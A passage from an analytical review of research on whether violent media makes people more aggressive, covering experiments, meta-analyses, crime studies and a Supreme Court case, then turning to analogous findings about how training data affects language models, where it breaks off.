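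These experiments are weak evidence about violence, because a Bobo doll is a toy made to be hit and nobody gets hurt. The children may have thought the adult was showing them how to play with it.

Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman combined several other mechanisms in the General Aggression Model. As Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, describe it, a person's character and situation first affect their thoughts, feelings and physical arousal. These affect how the person interprets events, and the person then acts, either on impulse or after some thought. Violent media could influence this process in three main ways:

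- Priming brings aggressive thoughts to mind. Someone who has just watched a fight may take an accidental shove for an attack.
- Learned scripts are familiar sequences of events, such as an insult followed by a punch. With enough repetition, a person may follow one automatically.
- Desensitisation weakens a person's distress at suffering, which would otherwise discourage them from causing it.

Scripts and desensitisation could build up over years, but *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) cites a suggestion that priming lasts less than five minutes. An experiment that tests people immediately after a game may therefore provide no evidence about lasting changes.

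A rival theory, the Catalyst Model, holds that biology and a stressful environment make some people aggressive, and that these people are also drawn to violent games. Etchells, Gage and colleagues (2016) explain in *Prospective Investigation of Video Game Use in Children and Subsequent Conduct Disorder* that, under this model, a violent game might influence the form a person's aggression takes, but the person would have been aggressive without it.

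### Does violent entertainment release aggression?

Many people who play violent games believe that playing makes them less aggressive by releasing their anger. Psychologists call this release catharsis, and most reject the idea. In 2002, Bushman published an experiment in which 600 students received insulting comments on essays they had written. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them. They ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who had sat quietly for two minutes.

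Kersten and Greitemeyer asked regular players of video games to fill in short questionnaires before and after each gaming session for two weeks. Playing improved the players' mood, and those whose mood had improved were more likely to believe that violent games reduce aggression. But in the first of two studies, players tended to report more aggressive feelings after violent games than after other games, and in the second, the violence of the game made no difference to those feelings. Kersten and Greitemeyer conclude that players mistake a better mood for a loss of aggression. Because the players chose their own games, the studies can't show what effect the violence itself had.

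### How laboratories measure aggression

Researchers can't let participants injure each other, so they measure milder behaviour. In the noise-blast task, participants believe they are racing an opponent to press a button, though the opponent usually doesn't exist. They choose the volume and length of the noise the opponent will hear after losing a round, and researchers count louder or longer noises as more aggressive. In the hot-sauce task, participants decide how much spicy sauce another person must eat, usually after learning that the person dislikes spicy food.

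Other tests measure aggressive thoughts. For example, participants complete a word beginning with "KI", and the researchers count "KILL" as aggressive but not "KISS" or "KIND". *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a way to check whether such results are plausible. The researchers would ask a separate group to write as many aggressive words as possible. If playing a violent game had nearly as large an effect as that instruction, something would probably be wrong with the experiment.

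Critics doubt that these tasks represent violence. The experimenter gives participants permission to cause mild discomfort, the victim can't retaliate, and participants may choose a loud noise just to win. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who chooses a louder noise after playing a violent game may be no more likely to hit anyone.

Researchers can also score the noise-blast task in many ways, such as by loudness, duration, both together, or only the first round. Przybylski and Weinstein report in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019) that more than 125 papers have used the task and scored it in more than 155 ways. Suppose a game has no effect and a researcher tries five scoring methods, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the methods were independent, the chance of at least one false positive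 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Scores from the same task overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

Another problem is that violent games often differ from other games in more than violence. They may be more competitive or frustrating, and either could make players aggressive. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, tried to separate violence from difficulty by modifying a game. They had 275 male students play one version and then decide how long another person should hold a hand in painfully cold water. Neither violence nor difficulty had a detectable effect on the time they chose.

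*Violent or competitive?*, a smaller experiment from 2025, compared violent and competitive material, using hot sauce to measure aggression. Its 90 participants had an average hot-sauce score of 3.82 after violent material and 2.85 after competitive material. The difference was largest for videos (4.87 against 3.50) and smallest for games (3.13 against 2.63). This is some evidence that violent content increases aggression beyond any effect of competition, but the games comparison included only 30 people.

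### The dispute over short-term experiments

The main case for an effect comes from Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues (2010), in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*. Their meta-analysis combined the results of more than 130 papers, with about 130,000 participants in total. They concluded that violent games are a "causal risk factor" for aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and for lower empathy. In the experiments they considered best, the average effect on aggressive behaviour was r = 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

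They also reported little publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder disagreed in 2017 after reanalysing the same data. Hilgard had outlined their methods in *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* (2016).

One method compares small and large experiments. Results from small experiments vary more, so some should fall well above the true effect and others well below it. If researchers publish only the high ones, small experiments will appear to find larger effects than big ones. A standard correction fits this line to the results:

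effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

The standard error measures how far chance is likely to move a result from the true value. It shrinks as an experiment grows, and b₀ estimates the result of an experiment with a standard error of zero. In an invented example, small experiments with a standard error of 0.15 average r = 0.30, and larger ones with a standard error of 0.05 average r = 0.14. The slope b₁ is (0.30 − 0.14) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) = 1.6, so b₀ is 0.14 − 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.06. In this example, a simple average of the published results would be several times too high.

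With corrections of this kind, Hilgard and his co-authors estimated that the short-term effect on aggressive behaviour was at most 0.15 and perhaps as low as 0.02. One method gave 0.08. An experiment needs about 140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, but about 960 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. Most of the experiments had far fewer than 960, and even the 275 students who played the modified game were too few to rule out such a small effect.

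The bias was strongest among the experiments that Anderson and colleagues had rated as best. That rating also involved judgement. *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* points out that it required the comparison game not to contain considerable violence, although researchers define violent games differently. In a reply to the reanalysis, Anderson and two colleagues accepted that selective publication had distorted the evidence but thought it had exaggerated the true effects only modestly.

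Preregistration prevents some of these problems because researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. Reason (2016) reports on a preregistered experiment that tested whether a violent game temporarily increased aggressive inclinations and found that it didn't.

Even a reliable short-term effect would not show what happens after months or years, which matters more to parents and governments. Most experiments last less than half an hour. Gelman (2018) criticised one that was described as long-term but lasted three days, with participants playing again each day.

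### Studies that follow people over time

Surveys taken at a single time find a fairly consistent link. In 37 surveys with 29,113 participants, the average correlation between playing violent games and aggression was about 0.21, and correcting for publication bias barely changed it. But aggressive people may choose violent games, and boys tend both to play more of them and to be more aggressive. Trials that take violent media away and crime records offer other ways to test for a causal effect, but most of the long-term evidence comes from measuring the same people twice. Researchers then estimate an equation such as:

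later aggression = β × earlier exposure + γ × earlier aggression + other factors

When each quantity is expressed in standard deviations, β measures how much more aggressive heavy players become than their earlier aggression would predict. Adjusting for earlier aggression removes some of the effect of people choosing games that suit them, but it can't account for unmeasured causes.

Prescott, Sargent and Hull's *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* (2018) combined 24 studies that measured physical aggression between three months and four years after measuring exposure to violent games. The studies had more than 17,000 participants in total, and the average age in each study was between 9 and 19. The average β was 0.11 when the analysis controlled only for earlier aggression, and 0.08 when it also controlled for every other factor that the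 studies had measured. Prescott, Sargent and Hull found no evidence of publication bias.

Other researchers found similar or smaller figures in their meta-analyses but interpreted them differently. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University and a leading critic of the claimed effect, combined 101 studies of children and teenagers in 2015. He estimated the link between video games and aggression at r = 0.06 and considered it minimal.

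In a preregistered analysis, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people. The average effect was r = 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084). They tested whether the effect exceeded 0.10, was larger in better studies and grew over longer periods, but none of these was the case. Effects tended to be smaller in studies with better measurement, as the table shows.

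| Feature of the study | With this feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised measure of aggression | 0.026 (17 samples) | 0.113 (11 samples) |
| Measure validated against clinical outcomes | −0.005 (5 samples) | 0.070 (23 samples) |
| Independent ratings of the games' violence | 0.028 (12 samples) | 0.079 (16 samples) |

In the ten samples that met at least three of the team's six standards of good practice, the average effect was only 0.012, and the confidence interval included zero. Studies that cited no conflicting research reported larger effects than those that did (0.114 against 0.032), which suggests that researchers' expectations influenced their results.

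This is good evidence that the average exaggerates any effect, but it doesn't prove that the true effect is zero. The comparisons in the table were exploratory, and many of the same studies had several of the features. A clinical questionnaire may also detect serious behavioural problems but miss milder aggression, which violent games might still increase. Researchers' expectations can bias results in either direction, and Ferguson wrote or co-wrote both of the preregistered studies in the analysis, neither of which found an effect. Studies that controlled for more of the recommended factors, such as family environment and mental health, did not report reliably smaller effects, which counts against the idea that those factors explain the whole link.

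The two teams also disagreed about ethnic differences. Prescott and colleagues found the largest effect among White participants and no significant effect among Hispanic participants. Drummond and colleagues replied that most of the Hispanic participants came from studies in one Texas city, and that these studies had used unusually well-validated measures of aggression. They saw no reason why the games would harm one ethnic group but not another.

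### How small is r = 0.059?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with another. A correlation of 0.059 therefore means that exposure to violent games accounts for about 0.35% of the variation in aggression among young people (0.059² ≈ 0.0035). This is approximate, because the 0.059 comes from studies that had already adjusted for other factors. The estimate of 0.078 from Prescott and colleagues gives 0.6%, and a correlation of 0.21 gives 4.4%.

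If exposure and aggression both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.059 would mean that about 51.9% of young people with above-average exposure were above average in aggression, compared with 48.1% of those with below-average exposure. With a correlation of 0.21, the figures would be about 56.7% and 43.3%.

Whether such a small difference matters depends partly on values. In Scientific American, the psychologist Douglas Gentile called media violence one risk factor among several, neither the biggest nor the smallest, while Ferguson said that Prescott and colleagues "don't find much". A tiny effect could still matter across hundreds of millions of players. It could also matter if it accumulated over a childhood, but Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects over longer periods, which doesn't support accumulation.

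They also argue that an effect below 0.10 may come from imperfect methods. For instance, some teenagers give extreme answers to every question as a joke, which makes unrelated things appear related. The team chose the 0.10 threshold before doing the analysis, but they admit that it is debatable. One reviewer of their paper preferred about 0.04 and another about 0.2.

In *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, Mathur and VanderWeele (2019) argue that the opposing meta-analyses agree more than their authors suggest. They looked at how effects vary between studies, not only at whether the average effect differs from zero. They concluded that violent games increase aggression in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by very little.

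In Drummond and colleagues' 20 samples of White participants, the average effect was 0.073 and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.055. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 91% of them are above zero, 31% are above 0.10 and 1% are above 0.20. One side can therefore say that the effect is nearly always positive, and the other that it is usually negligible. However, this method can't detect whether the same flaw has inflated the results of many studies. It also doesn't settle how large an effect must be to matter in everyday life, as the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* notes.

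### The most informative individual studies

Kühn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to last for months. They randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely or never played video games to Grand Theft Auto V, a violent crime game, to The Sims 3, a game about everyday life, or to no game. The two gaming groups played at home for eight weeks, averaging 35 hours of Grand Theft Auto V and 32 hours of The Sims 3. The researchers measured everyone's aggression, empathy, impulsiveness and mental health before the eight weeks, at least a day after the last session, and two months later.

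The team ran 208 statistical tests, four comparisons on each of 52 measures. About ten would have looked significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests and found no significant change. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about cause than any survey. But only 77 people completed the main part of the experiment, and with about 25 in each group it could reliably detect only an effect of roughly r = 0.3 or more. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect in adults, but it can't distinguish an effect of 0.06 from none or show what years of play do to children.

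Przybylski and Weinstein ran a preregistered survey of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and the same number of parents or carers. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month, and the researchers used official age-rating labels to decide which were violent. The adults rated the teenagers' behaviour, which avoided the usual problem of asking the same person about both games and aggression.

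The simple correlation between violent play and aggressive behaviour was 0.078. After the team allowed for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers considered themselves, it fell to 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. The interval clearly excludes 0.21, the figure from earlier surveys that the team had set out to test, but it includes 0.059.

*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed the same data and objected to the adjustment. If violent games make teenagers more aggressive in general, their descriptions of themselves will already reflect the effect, and adjusting for those descriptions will hide it. The paper also criticised the measures of aggression and violent play, and reported finding the usual link after using better measures and a different adjustment. The objection to the adjustment is reasonable, but the original data were already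 public, so the new analysis lacked the main protection of preregistration. A single survey also can't show whether the games or the aggression came first.

Johannes and colleagues (2022) used records of playing time from the makers of two online shooting games instead of relying on players' memories. They found that playing time had no measurable effect on aggressive feelings.

However, a 2003 study by Huesmann and colleagues found a long-term link. It followed 329 Americans who were 6 to 10 years old when it began. Their childhood exposure to television violence correlated with aggression about 15 years later (r = 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women). The study covers a much longer period than most research on games. The link remained when the team controlled for social class, intelligence and parenting, though other differences between the children's lives could still explain it.

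*Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) describes a more recent follow-up of middle-class children. Boys who, according to their parents, had watched violent television before starting school described themselves as more physically aggressive 11 years later. This result doesn't contradict the weak findings for games, because television may affect small children differently from how games affect teenagers.

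The British study by Etchells and colleagues followed 1,815 children from the age of 8 or 9 to 15. Children with shooting games at home were slightly more likely to have symptoms of conduct disorder, a pattern of seriously antisocial behaviour. With each step from no games to puzzle games to shooting games, the odds of being in a higher symptom category rose by 19%, but the confidence interval ran from no increase to a 42% increase. Only 26 of the children probably had the disorder. The children reported which games were in the house, not how much they played them.

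In *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, Greitemeyer (2019) reported that violent games can affect people who don't play them. Greitemeyer surveyed 980 American adults twice, six months apart. Those whose friends played more violent games at the start were slightly more aggressive later (β = 0.09), after allowing for their own earlier aggression. Greitemeyer argues that the games make the friends aggressive and that their aggression then spreads.

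The same data provide little support for the first step of that explanation. Participants' own play did not significantly predict their later aggression, and the estimate was slightly negative (β = −0.07). Greitemeyer suggests that the study's single question about playing was too imprecise to detect an effect. Participants also answered on behalf of their friends, so the result about friends may partly reflect the way aggressive people perceive those around them.

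### The dispute over Czech teenagers

The argument has continued into 2026, and much of it is now about statistics. Older studies mostly compare people who play many violent games with people who play few. Newer ones also test whether a particular teenager becomes more aggressive after playing violent games more than usual. Comparing each person with themselves removes the influence of stable differences between people, such as family background.

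Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, made both comparisons. They questioned Czech adolescents every six months for two years and found little support for the General Aggression Model. In *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026), Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data and rejected that conclusion, arguing that any effects had built up before the study began and would therefore appear mainly as differences between people.

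Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, replied that older participants should then show stronger effects than younger ones, and that neither analysis had found this. They also found errors in the new measure of exposure. One participant had played games with violence scores of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but Teng and Bushman's data listed the average as 4.

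Their own measure was crude too. They used only the most violent of up to three games each participant named, because they hadn't asked how long participants spent on each. When they tried other measures, some results changed, but none consistently supported the General Aggression Model.

They also object that supporters of the model can explain almost any result. According to their reply, Teng and Bushman suggested that a decrease in aggression after violent play fitted the theory of catharsis, which Bushman has long rejected. They therefore ask supporters to state in advance how large an effect the model predicts, at what age and after how much exposure.

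Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, surveyed 259 Chinese pupils three times over a year. Exposure to violent media predicted later aggression, and aggression to some extent predicted later exposure. But their statistical model did not separate changes within each pupil from lasting differences between pupils, so their results can't settle the disagreement over the Czech data.

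### The American Psychological Association's position

In 2015, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) reviewed 170 studies and concluded that violent games are consistently associated with more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and with less empathy. It found too little evidence to link the games to crime or delinquency.

In 2013, before the task force reported, 230 scholars wrote to the APA to warn that the evidence was too inconsistent to justify its policy statements on media violence. The APA's division for media psychology and government reviews in Australia and Sweden have also concluded that there is no evidence of harm strong enough to act on. Researchers later struggled to reproduce the task force's meta-analysis because it included some studies with no apparent relevant data and left out many others. Their own analysis found a negligible relationship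 with aggressive behaviour and a stronger one with desensitisation.

The APA revised its position in March 2020. It still described a small but reliable association between violent games and aggression such as yelling and pushing, but said there was insufficient evidence of a causal link to violent behaviour. It also warned that blaming violence on games distracts from better-established causes, such as a history of violence. Drummond and colleagues published their meta-analysis a few months later and urged the APA to be more open about how small the long-term association is.

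## Does taking violent media away make people less aggressive?

Taking violent media away may make children slightly less aggressive, but only a few trials have tested this, and their results were inconsistent. In the United States, assaults fell for a few hours when more people went to see violent films. Studies of violent games and crime have had conflicting results. The effect of removing violent media depends largely on what people do instead of watching or playing.

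### Why removal is a separate question

Laboratory experiments usually compare people who play a violent game with people who play a nonviolent one for the same length of time. A parent or government that removes the violent game has much less control over what replaces it. A teenager might switch to a gentler game, find another violent one, or go out and get into a fight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 young men would commit 3 assaults after watching a violent film, 2 after a non-violent film and 10 after an evening of drinking. Comparing the two films would correctly show that screen violence increases aggression. If cinemas withdraw the violent film, and a share q of its audience goes drinking while the rest watch the other film, the expected number of assaults is 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q. This exceeds 3 when q is greater than 1/8, so withdrawing the film increases violence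 if more than one in eight of the men go drinking instead.

The effect of taking violent media away also depends on who likes it. Suziedelyte (2019) points out in *Is it only a game?* that boys drawn to violent games may also be more likely to drink and loiter. If so, a game that keeps them at home prevents more trouble than one that appeals to calmer children.

### Trials with children

Thomas Robinson and colleagues at Stanford University published the best-known trial of taking media away from people in 2001. They worked with third and fourth graders, about 9 years old on average, at two similar schools in San Jose, California. One school gave 18 lessons over six months on cutting down on television, videos and video games, and the other gave none. Children at the first school tried to go ten days without any of these, then to keep to seven hours a week.

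By the end, children at the first school were less aggressive on two measures. Their classmates' ratings of their aggression fell by 2.4 percentage points relative to the other school (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.6). Playground observers recorded about one fewer act of verbal aggression per child every ten minutes. Physical aggression and parents' reports of aggression did not differ significantly, though both were lower at the first school.

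The trial had only one school in each group, so any other change at either school, such as in playground supervision, could have produced these differences. The lessons also reduced screen time of every kind, so the trial can't show whether violent content was responsible. Screen time may matter for reasons other than violent content. The Hospitalist's *Crazy not to try this new approach* describes a New Zealand study of 1,037 people in which each extra hour of television on childhood weeknights was associated with a 30% higher likelihood of a criminal conviction by age 26. The researchers did not record which programmes the children watched, and found no link between viewing time and convictions for violence.

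*Modifying media content for preschool children* (Christakis, Garrison and colleagues, 2013) tested replacing violent programmes without trying to reduce viewing. The trial included 565 parents of children aged 3 to 5. Case managers helped a randomly chosen group of parents swap violent programmes for educational ones and prosocial ones, which show people sharing and being kind. These parents received monthly calls and programme guides for the channels they had at home. The other parents, the control group, had as much contact with the team, but about nutrition. Total viewing rose in both groups. *Preschoolers Can Learn Good Things From TV* (Swanson, 2013) reports that the control children watched more violence, while the children whose parents had this help watched more prosocial and educational programmes.

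Parents rated their children's behaviour on a questionnaire where higher scores are better. After six months, the media-diet group scored 2.11 points higher overall (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 3.44). Scores for outward problems such as aggression improved by 0.68 points (0.06 to 1.30), and scores for social competence by 1.04 (0.34 to 1.74). About half of the overall gain was in social skills and about a third in aggression and similar problems. After a year, the effects were about as large, but the one on outward problems was no longer statistically significant. Boys from poorer families seemed to benefit most, with a gain of 6.48 points, though this estimate is imprecise (1.60 to 11.37).

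Parents took part in the programme and rated the results, so some may have guessed its purpose and reported what they hoped to see. According to Psyciencia's summary, many of the children also watched television in day care, which the programme did not cover. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the children had benefited from less violence or from more kindness on screen. *Positive Effects of Prosocial Cartoon Viewing on Aggression Among Children*, which reports an experiment in China, found less aggression shortly after children watched a prosocial cartoon, so the replacement shows may explain some of the benefit.

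Replacing violent media can also go wrong. *Evaluating the effect of educational media exposure on aggression in early childhood* (2012) followed children whose average age was about three and a half. Those who watched more educational media later showed more relational aggression, which means hurting others through their friendships, for example by leaving them out. Observers and teachers noticed the increase, and parents' reports showed it over more than two years. The psychologist Douglas Gentile suggested a reason in an article from Iowa State University (2013). Educational programmes often show characters being unkind so that they can learn a lesson at the end, but children between 2 and 5 usually don't connect the ending with what came before, so they may copy the unkindness and miss the lesson. The study did not assign children to programmes at random, so other differences between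 families could explain the link.

In Germany, Möller, Krahé and colleagues (2012) tested a five-week school course that both encouraged pupils to cut down on violent media and taught them to view it critically. The study compared pupils who took the course with pupils who did not, using a sample of 683 seventh and eighth graders. Several months later, pupils who had taken the course reported less use of violent media. They also reported less aggression, but only if they had been relatively aggressive at the start. This effect was similar for boys and girls, and seemed to come from pupils finding aggression less acceptable.

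Krahé summarises a longer follow-up in which pupils whose use of violent media was lower straight after the course were less physically aggressive a year later. After another year, the course's effects were no longer significant.

Pupils who have just learned that violent media is harmful may be reluctant to admit to using it or to behaving aggressively, which could inflate the results. Krahé also calls the assignment random but describes a matched control group taken from a larger survey, which would give weaker protection against hidden differences between the groups. And because the course combined explanation with cutting down on violent media, it is unclear which of them helped. Separating their effects would require a third group that learned to view violence critically but kept watching as much of it as before.

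### Violent films and assaults

Trials of this size can't detect changes in serious violence, which is rare. Economists have instead looked at what happens to crime when a popular violent film or game comes out. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared US cinema audiences from 1995 to 2004 with assaults reported to the police on the same days. It used a parents' website that rates films for violence from 0 to 10, and counted films rated 5 to 7 as mildly violent and 8 to 10 as strongly violent. The weekend audience for strongly violent films ranged from almost nobody to 12 million.

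Rain might both fill cinemas and keep people from fighting in the street, so the researchers adjusted for weather, season, holidays and major television events. They also predicted each day's audience from the number of people who saw the same films the following weekend. Audiences shrink at a fairly regular rate after a film's release, so this prediction reflects the films' popularity and leaves out one-off causes such as a wet Saturday. The table shows the estimated change in assaults per million people in the audience.

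| Type of film | 6 p.m. to midnight | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly violent | −1.3% | −1.9% |
| Mildly violent | −1.1% | −2.1% |
| Non-violent | −0.6% (not significant) | −0.6% (not significant) |

The fall in the evening occurs because people sitting in a cinema can't assault anyone outside it. Dahl and DellaVigna call this voluntary incapacitation. The effect is larger for violent films because they attract more young men, who commit a disproportionate share of assaults.

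The fall in assaults after midnight needs another explanation, because the audience has left the cinema by then. The most likely one is that moviegoers drank less, since American cinemas rarely sold alcohol. The reduction was about 1.5 times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for other assaults. It was also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could legally drink, as among those aged 17 to 20. Surveys of drinking away from home also suggested that moviegoers drank less, but were too imprecise to confirm it.

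Assaults did not rise on the following Monday and Tuesday, or over the next three weeks, so the films had not merely postponed them. Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults per weekend. That figure assumes none of the audience would have gone to a different film instead, so it probably overstates how many more assaults a ban on violent films would have caused. But their data suggest that many people would not have switched. When a million more people watched mildly violent films, strongly violent ones lost only about 196,000 viewers.

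### Can violent content still raise aggression?

The films could have reduced assaults overall even if their content made viewers more aggressive. In a simplified form of Dahl and DellaVigna's model, the effect of one more viewer is:

β = x(α₁ − σ₁) + (1 − x)(α₂ − σ₂)

Here x is the share of the audience from a high-risk group such as young men, and 1 − x is the share from everyone else. For each group, α is the violence that results from watching the film, and σ is the violence that would have resulted from what viewers would have done instead. Laboratory experiments compare α for violent and non-violent films. Crime figures measure β, which is negative whenever σ is large enough, regardless of how the film affects its viewers.

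The researchers used this model to look for an effect of content. If only the type of audience mattered, strongly violent films should have reduced assaults most, because they attracted the most young men. Judging by who rated films online, the gap in young male interest between strongly violent and non-violent films was 1.718 times the gap between mildly violent and non-violent films. In the hours after midnight, the unrounded reductions in assaults per million viewers were 0.60% for non-violent films and 2.05% for mildly violent films. If only audience mattered, the reduction for strongly violent films should therefore have been 0.60 + 1.718 × (2.05 − 0.60) = 3.09%, but it was 1.92%.

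The missing 1.17 points could be violence that the content provoked, as we would expect from laboratory experiments. If so, the content offset a little over a third of the reduction that came from keeping people away from riskier activities. The evidence is tentative, because chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The researchers also point out that the gap could arise without the content provoking violence, for example if men see mildly violent films with girlfriends and strongly violent ones with drinking companions.

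Like a short laboratory experiment, a comparison of one weekend with another can't detect harm that builds up over years.

### Violent games and crime

Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016), in *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, used a similar approach with sales of the 30 best-selling games in the United States from 2005 to 2011. They found no evidence that violent games increased crime, and some sign of a decrease. Their earlier draft, *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime* (2011), reported that violent content did promote violent crime, but that the time people spent playing prevented more of it than the content caused. ZEW, the German institute where Engelstätter worked, warned in a press release, *Video Games Contribute to Crime Rate Reduction*, that restricting violent games might reduce aggressive tendencies in the long term but raise crime in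 the short term. The published version supports only the weaker conclusion that the games did not make crime noticeably worse.

Impink, Kielty and colleagues (2020), in *Violent Video Games and Crime*, found the opposite for almost the same years. In the weeks after the release of a best-selling game rated Mature (unsuitable for children under 17), crime rose by 8% among young people and 2% among adults. Best-selling games rated suitable for everyone had no such effect. Mature games also had no such effect in counties that ban alcohol sales, so the researchers suggested that violent games increase crime only in combination with drinking.

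Cunningham and colleagues followed sales, while Impink and colleagues compared the weeks after each release with other weeks. The main release-date analysis covered only 24 games, so a few unusual weeks could strongly influence it. It also counted crime in general, including offences that have little to do with the games. Sales are an imperfect guide to how much people play, which could hide a real effect. Given these weaknesses, neither study is a strong enough reason to dismiss the other.

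Suziedelyte studied American boys aged 8 to 18 using a national survey. Some boys were interviewed soon after the release of a popular violent game, and others when there had been no recent release. Four to five months after a release, boys played games for 15 to 20 minutes longer on weekdays. The extra play was associated with a fall of about a third in the violence against other people that boys reported, but a rise of 36–44% in the destructive behaviour that their parents reported.

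Suziedelyte's explanation is that games make boys more excitable but keep them away from situations that lead to fights. This fits her finding that children spent less time away from home after a game's release. But a fall of one third is surprisingly large for 20 extra minutes of play a day, and boys don't always report their own violence accurately. Parents may also have noticed more broken objects simply because their sons were at home more.

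*Effects of violent media content* (Lindo, Swensen and Waddell, 2022) studied *The Ultimate Fighter*, a series that began in 2005 and brought mixed martial arts to a wide American audience. Crime, especially assault, fell in areas with more exposure to the series, starting in the month of the first episode and lasting for years. Crime in these areas had not been following a different trend from crime elsewhere before then, which makes a coincidence less likely. Large fights shown in bars and on pay-per-view also seemed to reduce violence, even though bars serve alcohol.

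An hour of television a week takes up too little of people's time to explain an effect that lasts for years, unless the series also got them to watch other fights regularly. In an interview republished by Nordot, Lindo cautioned that each study of this kind shows the effect only on people whom a particular film, game or programme persuaded to watch or play. A violent cartoon may not affect a 4-year-old the way a fighting series affects its fans.

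### Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association

In 2011, the United States Supreme Court considered whether the research justified California's ban on selling or renting violent games to anyone under 18. The court struck down the ban by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the justices, held that video games have the same constitutional protection as books and films. American law allows states to restrict children's access to sexual material, but it has no tradition of restricting their access to violence, which is common in fairy tales. California therefore had to prove that violent games caused a real problem and that restricting them was necessary to solve it. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. It argued that legislators could make their own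 judgement where studies conflicted, but Scalia replied that uncertain evidence was not enough to justify limiting free speech.

Scalia then turned to the studies, many of them by Craig Anderson. He argued that they showed at most a correlation between violent entertainment and tiny effects, such as children choosing louder noises for a few minutes after playing. He also argued that California had singled out games without good reason. Anderson had testified that the effects of games were about as large as those of violence on television, and had found similar effects from cartoons, which the state did not restrict. The law also let parents, aunts and uncles give children the same games, which made little sense if the games were dangerous.

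The first criticism is only partly fair, because the randomised experiments showed more than a correlation, although louder noises may be a poor measure of violence. The second is stronger, because even a real effect would not explain why the law covered games but not cartoons.

The court did not find that violent games were harmless, and the justices disagreed about the research. Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law because its wording was too vague, but thought the majority had been too quick to assume that games affect children no differently from books. Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that there was enough evidence of harm for the court to defer to California's legislators. Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the constitution gives no right to speak to children without going through their parents.

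The majority judged evidence about exposure and did not consider what teenagers would do if they couldn't buy the games. According to Suziedelyte, courts struck down every state law of this kind, so researchers have had no American sales ban to study.

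## How far does the comparison between viewers and models hold?

Comparing models with viewers can suggest experiments, but findings about one are not evidence about the other. A base model learns by imitation far more directly than a viewer does, and all its information about violence comes from the text it was trained on. The two fields of research are more alike than viewers and models are, because they share several methodological weaknesses.

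### Who makes the comparison

*Safety Pretraining* compares its method to raising a child. Parents first keep children in safe surroundings. Later, teachers introduce subjects such as violence and injustice, and children learn to avoid people who mean them harm. The paper presents filtering, rewriting and refusals as counterparts to these stages. However, it cites no research on children, and its main experiment did not follow this order, because the altered texts were in the training data from the start.

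Sam and colleagues came closer to testing whether the order of training material matters. They point out that people usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies, and they trained some models on safe text first. This helped with ordinary generation, as we would expect from the childhood analogy, but SafeBeam mostly worked best without it.

*Safety Pretraining* also proposes an "Outer Onion Hypothesis", in which post-training can remove a model's superficial faults but not those it learned early in pretraining. This resembles the belief that early childhood forms a person's character. The evidence is mixed. Comments on documents taught values better when they were included from the start of training, but descriptions of misbehaving AI did the most harm when they were included late.

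*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) borrows most directly from research on media use. "Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental decline that people blame on trivial online content. To look for a similar effect in models, the team gave four post-trained models further training on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts. The "junk" posts were short and popular, while the control posts were long and had no likes, replies or shares. After training on the junk posts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 57% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 72% after the control posts. Its risk score on a test of harmful requests was 89 out of 100 after the junk posts and 68 after the control posts.

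These posts were trivial rather than violent, so the experiment did not test the effect of depictions of harm. Imitation may also explain much of the result, with no need to compare the model to a brain. In 84% of its wrong answers after training on the junk posts, the model had not reasoned before answering, as might be expected of a model trained on very short texts. The risk score rose by 29 points when the team varied only the length of the posts, and by 6 when they varied only popularity. But popularity had the larger effect on the science questions, and the team argues that short posts alone can't explain the whole decline.

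### Models are trained to imitate

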